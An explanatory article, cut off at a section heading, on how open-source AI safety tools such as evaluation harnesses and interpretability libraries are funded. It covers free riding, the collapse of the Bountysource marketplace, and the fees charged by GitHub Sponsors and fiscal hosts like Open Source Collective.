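# Paying for shared open-source AI safety tools: bounties, sponsors and intermediaries

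## Why widely used safety tools are hard to pay for

Researchers use open-source AI safety tools to test AI models and study how they work inside. The tools are free, and their licences let anyone inspect, use, change and share the code. Somebody still has to write the programs, fix them and answer users' questions. Some people do this in their spare time. Others receive money from companies, governments, charities or individual donors, who differ a good deal in what they expect in return.

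One kind of safety tool is the evaluation harness, software that tests AI models in a standard way. It sends the model each task, supplies whatever the task requires (such as a command line inside a sealed-off computer), records the output and scores it by the same rule every time. Inspect is a harness from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its companion, Inspect Evals, is a collection of ready-made tests that had more than 90 entries by September 2025. The collection's maintainers say in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, that its users include the institute, its American counterpart CAISI, the research organisation RAND, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Without the collection, these users would often have to use research code that nobody maintains.

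Another kind is the interpretability library, which is software for reading and altering the internal activity of a neural network. TransformerLens is a well-known example. A researcher runs a language model on a sentence, stores the numbers each layer computes, overwrites some of them and lets the rest of the model run. Suppose the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The researcher replaces one layer's values with those from a run on a sentence about the Colosseum. If the answer changes to "Rome", that layer probably carries the information about place. Academic groups, students and independent researchers do this kind of work, mostly on models that anyone can download.

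### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who do not pay. Free software meets both conditions, since downloading it does not use it up and its licence gives away the right to exclude anyone. *Roads and Bridges* (Eghbal, 2016), a study sponsored by the Ford Foundation, traced open source's funding problems to this, because everybody uses the software and assumes that somebody else will support it.

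Suppose that 500 research groups each value a tool at $1,000 a year, and that maintaining it costs $150,000 a year. Together the groups gain $500,000, more than three times the cost, but no single group would spend $150,000 to get $1,000 worth of use. If they split the bill, each would pay $300 and come out $700 ahead. But one group's $300 is only 0.2% of the bill, so it will almost never decide whether the tool survives. If enough others pay, the group can keep its $300 and still use the tool, and if too few pay, its $300 won't save the tool. Each group therefore sensibly holds back, and all of them lose the tool.

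The result depends on the groups being small and alike. If one of them is a government institute to which the tool is worth $200,000, that institute will pay the full cost and still gain $50,000, while the other 499 use the tool for free. The funding lasts only as long as the institute's budget and interest do. Charging every group a compulsory $300 would also work in theory, but the tool would no longer be open source, and the fee would drive away casual users who might have become contributors. Eghbal compares charging for a programming language to charging people to speak English.

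OpenSSL, a free encryption library, had the same funding problem. By 2014, Eghbal reports, two-thirds of web servers relied on it. The foundation that collected its revenue had never received more than $2,000 a year in donations, and consulting work paid for one full-time developer. That April, two engineers working separately found Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the code since 2011 and let attackers read passwords and card numbers. The publicity first brought in about $9,000 from roughly 200 donors. Companies then gave more (the largest gift, from the Chinese phone maker Smartisan, was $160,000), and the project could pay four people for three years. Its users could evidently afford to support it, but most had not done so until the flaw affected them.

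### What open source is worth, and what organisations put in

The best-known estimate of the value of open-source software comes from the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. Because the software is free, they could not multiply price by quantity. According to The Decoder's *Study*, a press account of their working paper, they combined a census of open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code that runs companies' websites, then estimated what programmers would charge to write it all again. Rewriting every widely used package once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own version of each package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for this second figure.

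The $8.8 trillion estimate is the weakest of the three, though it has attracted most of the attention. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, pointed out that if open source vanished, a few firms would write replacements and sell them to the rest, so companies would not each rewrite it. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou work through that case in an appendix and, on Whitacre's reading, arrive at $177 million. This seems a fair objection to treating $8.8 trillion as a forecast of what companies would spend. But $177 million is less than a twentieth of the $4.15 billion it would cost to write the code once, so it can hardly be the software's full worth either. For someone who wants to fund shared tools, the $4.15 billion estimate is the most useful of the three, though it leaves out the yearly cost of maintenance.

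For the *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, Boysel, Nagle and colleagues (2024) worked with GitHub and the Linux Foundation, the largest industry body for open source, to survey organisations. Of the 501 responses, 159 contained usable sums. To value staff time, they multiplied the number of employees who work on open source by the share of their time spent on it, then by 1,920 hours a year and $45 an hour. By this method, the 159 organisations contributed $1.7 billion a year, 86 per cent of it in labour. The median contribution was about four full-time employees' work and $175,000 in cash. Scaling up to about 21,000 organisations worldwide, they estimated a total of $7.7 billion a year, or between $2.9 billion and $10.1 billion under other assumptions.

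This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. One respondent supplied $622 million of the $1.45 billion in labour. Boysel and colleagues knew that their sample leaned towards big contributors and reweighted it, since simple scaling would have produced $225 billion, roughly the entire wage bill for software developers in the United States. The labour hours that 47 respondents reported directly were worth only $9.1 million in total, or about $194,000 per respondent. The preferred method gives an average of $12.9 million, and still more than $7 million without the largest contributor. Different organisations answered the two questions, so the comparison is loose, but a gap that wide suggests that many organisations do not know how much they contribute.

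A later survey, *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution* (Boysel and Lawson, 2026), drew on 567 organisations, smaller numbers of which estimated their own benefits and costs. On average, using open source returned 4.8 times its cost, contributing code 3.6 times and giving money 2.4 times. Membership of an open-source foundation also returned 4.8 times its cost, though the Linux Foundation, which ran the survey, is itself such a foundation. The free-rider problem remains, because a company gets the return from use whether or not it contributes, and an average ratio does not show what it would lose if it stopped contributing.

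Respondents to the same survey reported benefits from contributing that the example of the 500 identical groups leaves out. Two-thirds said that maintainers deal with their security problems and bug reports faster once they contribute, and 84 per cent of contributors said that they succeed in influencing a project's plans more than half the time. Free riders get neither benefit, which helps explain why anybody pays at all. It also means that those who pay tend to ask for particular changes to the project.

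### Features end, maintenance does not

A programmer can quote a price for a new feature because the job can be described in advance and has a clear end, as in "Make the harness work with this company's models, so that these checks pass." Maintenance is harder to price because it is ongoing and nobody can list next year's repairs today. When a stranger submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, a maintainer has to read it, run it and ask for corrections before merging it. When a package the tool depends on releases a new version, something breaks. When a new model has a different internal layout, the interpretability library cannot load it until someone writes the conversion.

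Software updates can break safety tests. The Inspect Evals maintainers describe on Manifund how package conflicts stopped some evaluations from working entirely after a Hugging Face package moved to version 4.0.0. Other updates leave a test running but change how it behaves without anyone noticing. Because there is no crash to prompt someone to look for the fault, a wrong score can end up in a safety report. Maintenance work also grows as a tool gains users, who report more bugs and propose more changes, and with every finished feature, which somebody must keep working. A donor who pays for new features but not upkeep therefore leaves the maintainers with more unpaid work than before.

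Payers nonetheless prefer to fund new features. One respondent to Boysel and colleagues, whose organisation had built several popular tools, complained that funders "like to pay for new features but not closing issues and basic maintenance". Andrew Godwin, a core developer of the web framework Django, found a similar limit when raising money himself. Eghbal recounts that Godwin raised £17,952 from 507 backers for database work, reaching his target in under four hours. He concluded that crowdfunding fits open source poorly because it requires "something you can entirely bound and describe up front".

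The preference is understandable, because funders of maintenance have trouble seeing what their money bought. According to *Building a Method* (2026), an account of how Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency developed its evaluation framework, no method for measuring the impact of open-source funding is widely accepted. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) compares each of four projects paid for by the agency's fund with a weighted mix of similar unfunded projects, which stands in for what would have happened without the money. Funding raised the number of code changes, pull requests and newly reported issues, but had no significant effect on releases, closed issues or the number of contributors.

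Domenech Burin works for the agency, and four projects out of 187 is limited evidence. She warns that a rise in code changes can mean that a project is active or that it has many problems to fix. But if the result about contributors holds more widely, a small tool that depends on one maintainer would still depend on that person when the money ran out.

### Ways of paying

A bounty is a payment promised in advance for a specified result and made only once the project accepts that result. Sponsorship pays a project or maintainer, once or regularly, without specifying a result. For example, the software company Sentry raised its open-source budget from $750,000 to $1,000,000 this year, according to *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (Miricioiu, 2026). A matching fund adds to other donors' gifts according to a stated rule. Grants support a proposed piece of work or a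 period of time, and they can be large. *Linux Foundation secures $12.5 million to strengthen open source security* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports one such sum from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies. A contract requires the recipient to do agreed work for the payer. The Sovereign Tech Fund's agreements, for example, start at €50,000 and run for six to 24 months.

The remaining arrangement is a nonprofit that employs or pays the maintainers and is funded either by large donors or by an endowment, which is capital that it invests and does not spend. An endowment needs a lot of capital to produce a small income. The Open Source Endowment had raised $693,000 and plans to pay out only its investment income, about 5 per cent a year, in grants of around $5,000, according to OpenNET's *Учреждён фонд Open Source Endowment, формирующий целевой капитал для финансирования открытого ПО*,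 a Russian-language news report. That makes about seven grants a year. An endowment paying out 5 per cent a year would need $3 million to cover the $150,000 tool in the invented example.

Organisations that pay cash mostly buy people's time. *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) breaks down $162 million from the 2024 survey: 57 per cent went to contractors, 37 per cent to foundations, projects and communities, 4 per cent to individual maintainers and 1 per cent to bounties. A footnote in the full report by Boysel and colleagues contradicts this by ranking bounty platforms second, behind contractors. The 1 per cent figure is easier to believe because it comes with a dollar total, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

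### Three things called a bounty

In open-source software, a bounty is usually a payment for a feature or repair, made to whoever writes the code and gets it merged. Organisations that test AI models also pay bounties for new test tasks. Each task needs a problem for a model to attempt and a way to score the attempt, and the buyer may keep the task private so that no developer trains a model on it. In computer security, a bug bounty rewards a person who reports a flaw in a program. AI companies have extended the practice to models, paying people who get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

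Rewards for finding flaws in AI models pay for information about one company's product, mainly for that company to act on. Paying for tools serves a different purpose. A company could run a generous reward programme while the harness that tests its models had nobody to review pull requests.

Bounties also create work for whoever judges the submissions. Eghbal quotes Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, complaining that security bounties attracted people looking for easy money. He had to follow up on their supposedly serious reports, most of which he found worthless. Eghbal sees a similar risk with bounties for features. An outsider who does not know the project may submit poor code, collect the bounty and leave, or a company may offer a large bounty for a feature the maintainers never wanted. The maintainer has to review the code either way, but the bounty normally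 goes to the person who wrote it.

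## Bountysource: a bounty marketplace that stopped paying

Much of what researchers know about feature bounties comes from Bountysource, a website where anyone could offer money for a fix or a new feature in an open-source project. In its later form it ran from 2012 to 2023, when it stopped paying developers who had finished the work.

### How a bounty worked

Open-source projects list faults and requests publicly, mostly on code-hosting sites such as GitHub, and programmers call each entry an issue. On Bountysource, someone who wanted an issue dealt with was called a backer. The backer entered the issue's web address and chose a sum. Under Bountysource's *Terms of Service*, the backer paid the full amount immediately and could add to it later, but could not reduce or cancel it. Other people could put money on the same issue.

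Bountysource listed the offer and held the money. A developer who wanted the bounty wrote the code and sent it to the project as a pull request. The project's maintainers decided what to merge, and the first fix they merged won the bounty. Bountysource did not check the code. The winning developer then filed a claim on the site, and Bountysource emailed the backers. It paid at once if they all approved, or after two weeks if none of them objected.

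Approving a claim was fiddly. According to mrbluecoat's *Bountysource payment process (backer tutorial)* (2017), the email had no button for approving the claim, and an "Accept" button appeared on the site only after every backer had clicked a thumbs-up icon. The author later added a note at the top of the tutorial, complaining of poor support and expensive fees and directing readers to a rival.

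Bountysource charged nothing extra to post a bounty. It took its 10 per cent fee when money left the site, so the developer bore it unless the backer had raised the bounty to compensate. *BountySource Payouts*, the FreeCAD Project Association's guide for contributors to a free design program, recommends raising the bounty and gives the example of $110 to cover a $100 expense. That is slightly too little, since the payee would get $99 after the fee, and a full $100 takes a bounty of $111.11. If developers left their earnings on the site, the terms allowed a monthly inactivity fee after 90 days of $10 plus 10 per cent of the balance, which would use up $100 in seven months.

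Accounts differ on whether backers could get their money back. The terms rule out refunds, but *Studying the Association between Bountysource Bounties and the Issue-addressing Likelihood* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that backers who offered more than $100 could set an expiry date and recover the money if nobody had claimed it by then. The company may have changed the rule. Smaller bounties stayed on the issue indefinitely, even when the issue no longer mattered. In one of the paper's examples, a backer put $5 on a feature for an Ubuntu Phone app almost a year after someone had requested it. The project closed the request because Ubuntu Phone was no longer in use, and the backer did not get the $5 back.

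### From relaunch to bankruptcy

Warren Konkel and David Rappo started Bountysource in 2004 as a complete management system for open-source projects, with code storage and issue lists as well as bounties. They spent a few months on it before other jobs got in the way, and development stopped in March 2008. When they came back to it, they kept only the funding side. Kanda, Guo and colleagues date the oldest bounty on the new site to September 2012 in *Towards Understanding an Open-Source Bounty*.

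Konkel gave early figures in an interview with Hamilton (2013), *Bountysource CEO talks open source crowdfunding and bounties for developers*. Backers had posted about $20,000 in bounties that year, and developers had collected 10 to 20 per cent of it. At a 10 per cent fee, that would have earned the company $400 at most. The low share is not surprising, because the site was new and many of the bounties had not had time to attract developers. Investors had nonetheless just put $1.1 million into the company. One fundraising campaign on the site, for the JS-Git project, raised $34,596, more than all the bounties together.

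Bounties grew but brought Bountysource little revenue. Zhou and colleagues counted $406,425 in bounties on GitHub issues opened between October 2012 and October 2017. Developers had collected $218,624 of that by April 2018, and a 10 per cent fee on the collected amount comes to less than $22,000 for more than five years of trading. Bounties on other sites, which hosted 23 per cent of the total, would have added some revenue.

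In December 2017 a cryptocurrency company called CanYa bought a majority stake in Bountysource. It announced 60 days without fees and invited users to withdraw outstanding payments. On the mailing list of OpenSCAD, a free 3D modelling program, MichaelAtOz (2017) asked in *Bountysource developments* what the fees would be afterwards, whether CanYa would convert the dollars into its own coin, and whether the project should hurry to pay out its open bounties.

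On 16 June 2020 the company emailed users a new clause, due to take effect on 1 July. If no project had accepted a solution within two years of a bounty's posting, Bountysource would keep the money. Backers with bounties from before 30 June 2018 could move them to another issue, but only by emailing the support team before the deadline. The makers of elementary OS, a Linux-based operating system, complained in *Goodbye, Bountysource* (2020) that this gave backers two weeks, when support often took longer than that to answer. The company withdrew the clause the next day.

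Of the bounties that Zhou and colleagues studied, $146,435 was on issues still open in April 2018. By June 2020 all of those bounties were more than two years old, so the clause would have given the company any of that money that developers had not since earned and backers had not recovered. elementary withdrew its funds and closed its account. In a message to the OpenSCAD list, Paul (2020) welcomed the reversal but doubted that it settled the matter.

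The Blockchain Group, a French company, became Bountysource's owner on 1 July 2020, the day the clause would have taken effect. Users were complaining about missing payments by May 2023, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *The Blockchain Group suspends stock trading in apparent financial crisis*. The group halted trading in its shares, disclosed "financial difficulties" and opened talks with its creditors. In November 2023 it announced that it had filed for bankruptcy.

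Boehs's *Bountysource Stole at Least $21,000 from Open Source Developers* has the best list of losses, collected from developers waiting for payment. The video app NewPipe reported more than $6,000, FreeCAD $4,279.10, and two individuals $4,000 and $3,500. Eight smaller claims bring the total to $21,702.10. These figures are the claimants' own and cover only finished work. They exclude backers' money on unsolved issues, which may well have been the larger sum. ossfund's *Bounty Source*, a directory entry last updated in September 2024, lists more than 2,000 active bounties for the discontinued site.

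Boehs calls this theft. The complaints establish that the company left finished work unpaid, but an insolvent company can do that without theft. In *Resolvr*, another marketplace similarly claims that whoever ran Bountysource "likely misused the escrowed funds". It offers no financial accounts to support this, and it had a competing product to sell.

### Did the money get issues fixed?

Bountysource published its data, so it is one of the few open-source funding schemes that outsiders have been able to study closely. Zhou and colleagues took 5,445 bounties on 3,509 GitHub issues in 1,203 projects and checked their status after 200 days. Developers had fixed the issue and collected the money in 43.0 per cent of cases. Another 37.3 per cent of the issues were still open, and 19.7 per cent were closed with the bounty unclaimed.

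The researchers read all 692 issues in the unclaimed group and found that developers had fixed 479 of them. Including the paid issues, developers fixed about 57 per cent of all issues with bounties. Only 19 of the 479 discussions gave a reason for leaving the money. In nine, several people had worked together and none of them felt entitled to a bounty that only one person could collect. In seven, the developer did not want to be paid. A contributor to Brython, a version of the Python language for web browsers, asked backers to remove every bounty from the project. A developer at Facebook turned one down because fixing the issue was already his job.

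Half of the issues carried $30 or less in total. After allowing for other recorded differences between issues, Zhou and colleagues estimated that the chance of a paid fix rose only from 45 per cent at $5 to 54 per cent at $150, and then stayed level. Timing was much more strongly associated with success than bounty size was. The chance fell from 53.2 to 30.1 per cent when a backer posted the first bounty more than six months after someone had opened the issue.

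Projects with more experience of bounties also had more success with them. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, had 43 paid bounties and one open one. Projects with a single bountied issue had a success rate of 37.4 per cent, and in those projects the size of the bounty was the factor most closely tied to the result. A safety tool offering its first bounty would be in this second group, so the group's success rate is a better guide for a backer than ESLint's.

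Zhou and colleagues advise backers, roughly, to pay early and offer about $150, but their data cannot show that this would work. Every issue in the sample had a bounty, so there is no way to tell how many of the same issues volunteers would have fixed for free. The 479 unclaimed fixes suggest that they would have fixed some. Also, an issue that has sat untouched for six months is often there because it is hard, and it would probably have stayed open whenever the money arrived. Hard issues may also attract bigger bounties, which could explain why higher sums went with lower success in the projects that used bounties most.

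A fix can even prompt a bounty. The study used the total that an issue had attracted, and backers could keep adding to it. Kanda and colleagues found bounties that backers had posted after the maintainers had merged the fix, apparently as a thank-you. Such a bounty counts as a success although it didn't cause the fix. *Bounties in Open Source Development on GitHub* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, described the factors as having an "impact" on whether issues were fixed. The published version describes an association, which is all the evidence supports.

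In 31 projects, Kanda and colleagues found that 30.0 per cent of issues with bounties were closed, against 61.6 per cent of those without. This comparison does not settle the question either, since backers probably pay for the issues that volunteers avoid, and projects close many ordinary issues quickly because the report was wrong or the request unwelcome.

*Facilitating Wise Decision-Making for Bounty Backers in Open Source Software Communities* (2026) reports the opposite. It covers 10,561 bountied issues from Gitcoin, a cryptocurrency-based platform, and finds a resolution rate 12 per cent higher than for issues without bounties, though resolution took 33 days longer. None of these studies took a set of comparable issues and put bounties on a random half, which would be necessary to measure the effect of the money.

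### Who paid and who earned

Almost no one made a steady living from bounties, although Konkel had told Hamilton that he wanted open-source developers to be able to earn a living on the platform. In *Studying Backers and Hunters in Bounty Issue Addressing Process*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) followed 882 developers who had won bounties. Of these, 56.7 per cent had earned $100 or less in total, and 2.7 per cent, about two dozen people, had earned more than $2,000.

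Companies made up 4.8 per cent of backers and supplied 46.4 per cent of the money. IBM was an extreme case. Kanda and colleagues counted 86 IBM bounties averaging $2,952, mainly for features or fixes on particular computer architectures, and 463 from elementary averaging $47. They thought IBM's offers looked more like hiring a developer than rewarding a casual contributor. That seems fair, and it suggests that a company with a large, well-defined job and a budget for it can use a bounty much like a contract.

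The data offer only limited support for Eghbal's worry about outsiders who take the money and leave. About two-thirds of the bounty winners whose history the 2021 study could trace had contributed code to the project before, and they fixed 71.8 per cent of the issues. Larger bounties were no better at attracting newcomers. So the site mostly paid people who already knew the software, which is reassuring about quality but disappointing for anyone hoping that bounties will bring in new contributors.

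### Who held the money

Every payment to Bountysource belonged solely to the company from the moment it arrived, under a clause in its terms headed "Not a Bank, Trust or Escrow". A backer therefore had no deposit to recover. A developer whose fix the maintainers had merged had a claim on the company, probably alongside everyone else it owed money. People often describe sites like Bountysource as escrow services, but an escrow agent keeps other people's money apart from its own until they have met agreed conditions, which normally keeps the money out of creditors' reach in an insolvency.

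Long waits made this worse, because a bounty has to be held until somebody solves the problem, which may take years or never happen. Sponsorship payments pass through the platform to the maintainer, so the platform holds little of that money at any one time. In April 2018 Bountysource owed or held about $188,000 on the unpaid issues in the 2020 study, more than eight times what its fee would have earned on the paid ones. A struggling owner with that much of other people's money and so little income of its own has an obvious temptation to keep it, and the 2020 clause would have allowed that under the contract.

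Later marketplaces have tried other arrangements. GitGig lets backers reclaim a bounty, less its fee, after a year. If they don't do so within 90 days, GitGig may keep the money. Bountysource had a similar clause, but GitGig gives backers fairer warning. Resolvr removes the middleman who holds the money.

Backers can also promise the money and pay when the work is done, so the platform holds no money to lose. The developer then bears the risk, because some backers will not pay. Bount, which collects pledges, allows for this in its example of a $1,000 bounty, of which it collects $980. It then takes 10 per cent of that and the payment company Stripe takes $41.22, so the developer receives $840.78.

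Most of the fees are close to Bountysource's, though the same party doesn't always pay them. Gitcoin introduced a 10 per cent fee on top of the bounty, so a funder offering $100 paid $110 and the developer received the full $100. Polar, a funding platform for developers, took 5 per cent plus Stripe's charges out of the payment. IssueHunt's *Where open source grows* describes a marketplace that adds its own and sponsors' money to what backers offer.

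Polar also ran into a tax problem. In May 2024 birkjernstrom announced in *Upcoming changes to Issue Funding* that backers who paid only on completion would owe value added tax where it applied, because they were buying a result. Money paid in advance would avoid the tax only because Polar was turning it into a donation. These backers would lose their seven days to review and dispute the work, and the project would get the money whatever happened to the issue.

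### Who did the reviewing

Holding the bounty money more safely would have protected the developers on Boehs's list, but it would not have helped the maintainers. They decided who won a bounty by choosing which fix to merge, and they earned nothing for it unless they had written the fix themselves.

The projects where bounties worked best seem to have needed still more work from their maintainers. Issues with a label advertising the bounty were more likely to end in a paid fix. Zhou and colleagues also found that eight of the nine projects that used bounties most had written instructions on how their bounties worked, compared with 31 per cent of occasional users and 5 per cent of projects with a single bountied issue. Someone had to write those instructions and apply those labels. When contributors to Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, discussed labelling bounties in *RFC* (2022), one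 contributor was "very wary about it adding additional work for the maintainers".

A developer of LilyPond, a program for typesetting music, described another kind of overhead in a comment under Hamilton's interview. He said his project had tried bounties, and often the largest part of the job was finding the people who had promised the money and persuading them that he had solved their problem. Most of them had found a workaround long before.

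His deeper objection was that good programmers avoid problems through careful design, which leaves little to put a bounty on. He compared living on bounties to giving away a car and living off the repairs. He lived instead on donations from users who had no say in what he did, though he admitted that donations would not pay everyone who worked on LilyPond.

*Crowdfunding and Bounties*, in the online handbook Producing Open Source Software, makes the related point that a bounty treats development as a single event and provides nothing for upkeep afterwards. Offering a larger bounty would still leave that upkeep unfunded.

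A marketplace could give maintainers a share of each bounty, as GitGig does. But a maintainer who earns money when an issue closes has a reason to merge code that needs more work. Paying for the review, whether or not the code is merged, avoids this. elementary moved towards such an arrangement when it left Bountysource for GitHub Sponsors, a service for regular payments to maintainers. Supporters who give $50 a month can pick any elementary issue, and elementary's developers will spend at least an hour investigating it. Supporters may not get a fix, but the money goes to the people who maintain the software.

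## GitHub Sponsors and Open Collective: sponsorship and what it costs to pass money on

A sponsor doesn't ask for a particular result, so nobody has to judge whether the developer has earned the money. Someone still has to collect the money and pay it out, and some projects also need someone to sign contracts and deal with tax. GitHub Sponsors does little more than transfer the money, and charges a fee of 0 to 6 per cent. Open Collective works with organisations that also handle the legal and financial work, usually for about 10 per cent.

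### GitHub Sponsors

GitHub started Sponsors in 2019. A maintainer or project sets up a profile listing several monthly or one-off amounts, and may promise a reward for each. The sponsor picks one and pays through their existing GitHub bill. Anyone can give, but GitHub pays only recipients who live in one of about 100 listed countries and territories. Mainland China, Pakistan and Ukraine are not on the list.

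Under GitHub Sponsors' terms, the payment company Stripe, not GitHub, holds the money in accounts for the developers' benefit and sends it on. This makes sponsors and maintainers much safer than they were with Bountysource, which owned the money it held, but they depend on Stripe because GitHub accepts no responsibility for what Stripe holds. New recipients wait 60 days for their first payment, as a check against abuse, and Stripe then pays them every month.

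Maintainers who receive money through GitHub Sponsors pay their own expenses and settle any refunds directly with the sponsor. GitHub withholds tax where the law requires it but does not provide accounting services. When several people run a project, they have to agree on who receives the money and how to share it.

GitHub Sponsors charged no fees for nearly four years. GitHub (2023) then began charging sponsoring organisations 3 per cent for its own service, plus another 3 per cent if they pay by card. Gifts from individuals remain free, so GitHub covers the card charges on them. A large company can absorb that expense to keep developers on its site, but a platform whose only business was funding would need another source of income to cover it.

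GitHub also offered to match gifts to each developer, up to $5,000 over the developer's first 12 months, if the developer applied before 1 January 2020. The offer excluded organisations, both as givers and as recipients. It also excluded gifts from anyone with a published Sponsors profile, which made it harder for two developers to sponsor each other and both collect the match. GitHub decided case by case who qualified. Unlike Gitcoin's formula, GitHub's matching did not depend on how many people gave.

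A developer whose sponsors gave $417 a month would have received about $833 a month for a year, then dropped back to $417 when the $5,000 match ran out. This matching gives developers a reason to sign up and look for sponsors early, but it is a poor basis for a maintainer's budget unless the first year brings in enough new sponsors to replace it.

### Open Collective and the fiscal host

Open Collective is a website where a group can raise money and show the public what it receives and spends. Each group's page is called a collective. The money goes to a fiscal host, a legal entity that holds it and pays it out for projects that have no legal entity of their own. Most of the open-source projects on the site use a host called Open Source Collective, a nonprofit separate from Open Collective.

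Suppose four volunteers in different countries maintain an interpretability library, and a company offers them $20,000 for a year's work on it. The library is not a legal entity, so it cannot sign an agreement or open a bank account. One of the four could take the money personally, but would then be liable for the contract and might owe tax on the other three's shares. If they use a host, the company pays the host, which reviews the agreement and usually signs it. The volunteers then submit bills, which the host checks and pays.

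Open Source Collective charges 10 per cent of incoming funds, according to its *For Projects*. Until 2021, each transaction showed this as two 5 per cent fees, one for the host and one for the company that ran the website (Irving 2021, *Our fees aren't changing, but how we show them is*). Hosts now pass 15 per cent of their fee to the platform, according to Open Collective's *Pricing*, and donors can add a tip for the platform. Of the $100 fee on a $1,000 gift, Open Source Collective keeps $85 and the platform gets $15.

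The host accepted $12.6 million in 2024 and paid out $9.7 million, according to *$50 Million for Open Source Software* by its executive director, Benjamin Nickolls (2025). About $8.2 million of the payout, or 85 per cent, went to maintainers and contributors for their time, and most of the rest paid for servers and subscriptions. Nickolls also describes the total payout as 85 per cent of what came in, but that is right only after deducting the host's fee; it was 77 per cent of the full $12.6 million.

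In 2021 the projects had spent only 44 per cent of the money they received. One of Nickolls's aims was to remove "the stigma around money in open source", but he does not claim credit for the change. The 2021 figure suggests that volunteers who have raised money may still struggle to agree on whom to pay.

### What reaches the maintainer from $1,000 a month

Several other nonprofits act as hosts. Software Freedom Conservancy, which takes in free-software projects, keeps 10 per cent from most of them and sometimes more from those that run events, according to its *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement*. A project that joins formally becomes part of the organisation, rather like a division of a company. The Conservancy says this gives the project's leaders some protection from personal liability. It will also run a project's elections.

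Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* sets a fee of 15 per cent for projects that join after June 2026 and need a full legal home, and 10 per cent for those that only need someone to receive grants and pass them on. The Linux Foundation has the cheapest offer. Its *About LFX Crowdfunding* lists no fees, including card charges, until the service has raised $10 million. This is an introductory subsidy, so projects should expect the price to change.

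Card and transfer charges usually come on top of a host's fee. They are 1 to 5 per cent, depending on how the donor pays, according to a slide from a talk about the programming language PHP, which uses Open Source Collective. Open Collective says that neither it nor the host adds to these charges, and that hosts calculate their fee on the full gift, before the charges are deducted.

| Route | Fee | Left from $1,000 | What the fee buys |
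|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Sponsors, individuals | None | $1,000 | Collection and payment |
| GitHub Sponsors, company paying by card | 6% | About $940 | Collection and payment |
| GitHub Sponsors, company paying by invoice | 3% | About $970 | Collection and payment |
| Open Source Collective | 10%, plus 1–5% processing | $850–$890 | Legal status, bank account, contracts, checking and paying bills, official registrations |
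| Software Freedom Conservancy | 10%, sometimes more for events | $900 before processing | A legal home, some liability protection, advice, elections |
| Educopia | 15%, or 10% for passing on grants | $850 or $900 before processing | Full legal responsibility, or receipt of grants only |
| Linux Foundation | None for now | $1,000 | Fundraising page and fiscal hosting |

NumFOCUS, a host for scientific software, would also suit a research tool, but it has suspended new applications while it updates its financial and administrative systems. It has given no date for accepting them again.

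GitHub's help pages don't make clear whether the 6 per cent fee comes out of a company's gift or is added on top, but the difference is small. If a company has $1,000 to spend, the maintainer gets $940 in the first case and $943 in the second.

With card charges of 3 per cent, a project at Open Source Collective receives $870 a month, $70 less than through GitHub with a company card. The difference is $840 a year. A single maintainer who can receive money personally and has no contracts to sign gets little in return for that $840. For the four volunteers in the example, the same amount would not pay for much of a lawyer's time, and they could hardly accept the company's offer without a host.

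A percentage fee suits some projects much better than others. At 10 per cent, a host collects $100 from a project that raises $1,000 a year and $50,000 from one with a grant of $500,000, though the large grant probably doesn't take 500 times the work. Small projects pay little for hosting that is expensive to provide. Software Freedom Conservancy says its 10 per cent "generally does not cover all of the work", whereas Open Source Collective says the same percentage covers all its running costs. Both statements may well be true, because the two offer different services.

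A host's tax status can matter as much as its fee. US tax law distinguishes charities, called 501(c)(3) organisations, from business associations, called 501(c)(6) organisations. Open Source Collective and the Linux Foundation's service belong to the second group. Open Source Collective warns that some donors can fund only charities, so maintainers who hope for money from philanthropic foundations should check a host's status before choosing it.

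### Gratipay: too little money and a legal problem

Gratipay began in 2012 as Gittip and let donors give a weekly sum to people and teams. It charged no compulsory fee. According to Boddie's *The End of Gratipay*, it invited donors to set aside part of their giving for the service and passed on card charges at cost. To keep those charges low, it billed each donor once a week for all their gifts, then sent each recipient one combined payment. Someone who gave $1 to each of ten projects therefore paid for one card transaction instead of ten.

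It also meant that a small website was collecting money from many people and distributing it to many others, the kind of business that financial regulation covers. In 2015 Gratipay lost its payment partner, Balanced Payments. While moving to another system, it discovered legal problems with its own model and "went out of business", according to its announcement, which the P2P Foundation reproduces. It soon reopened under terms that allowed payments to teams but no longer to individuals.

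Some of its developers used its code, which was free software, to start Liberapay in France. Liberapay does not let recipients offer rewards, so unlike Patreon it does not have to collect value added tax on the payments. Polar later faced a similar tax question with its bounties.

Boddie thinks the interruption and the uncertainty afterwards probably started Gratipay's decline towards closure. He also describes its later attempts to attract companies. One was a trial with npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, that would show companies whose work they used and make it easy to pay for it. The idea was sensible, but he suspects that by then Gratipay lacked the resources to change direction again.

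Voluntary fees made it harder for Gratipay to cover its costs, but it probably handled too little money to support itself on any normal fee. Its founder, Chad Whitacre, is quoted in Changelog's *The End of Gratipay* as saying that it moved $1.1 million from dozens of companies to hundreds of projects over five and a half years, an average of $200,000 a year. A compulsory fee of 10 per cent, like Bountysource's, would have brought in $20,000 a year, which would not pay for one programmer. Gratipay would have needed many times more donations to support itself.

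Gratipay announced in the autumn of 2017 that it would close, and kept making existing payments until 28 December. It suggested that users move to Liberapay, Patreon, Open Collective or Bountysource, according to a Liberapay member's report at the time (Zatalyz, 2017, *Gratipay ferme ; l'avenir du financement du libre*). A cryptocurrency company was buying Bountysource at about the same time.

### The Open Collective Foundation: growth that cost more than it earned

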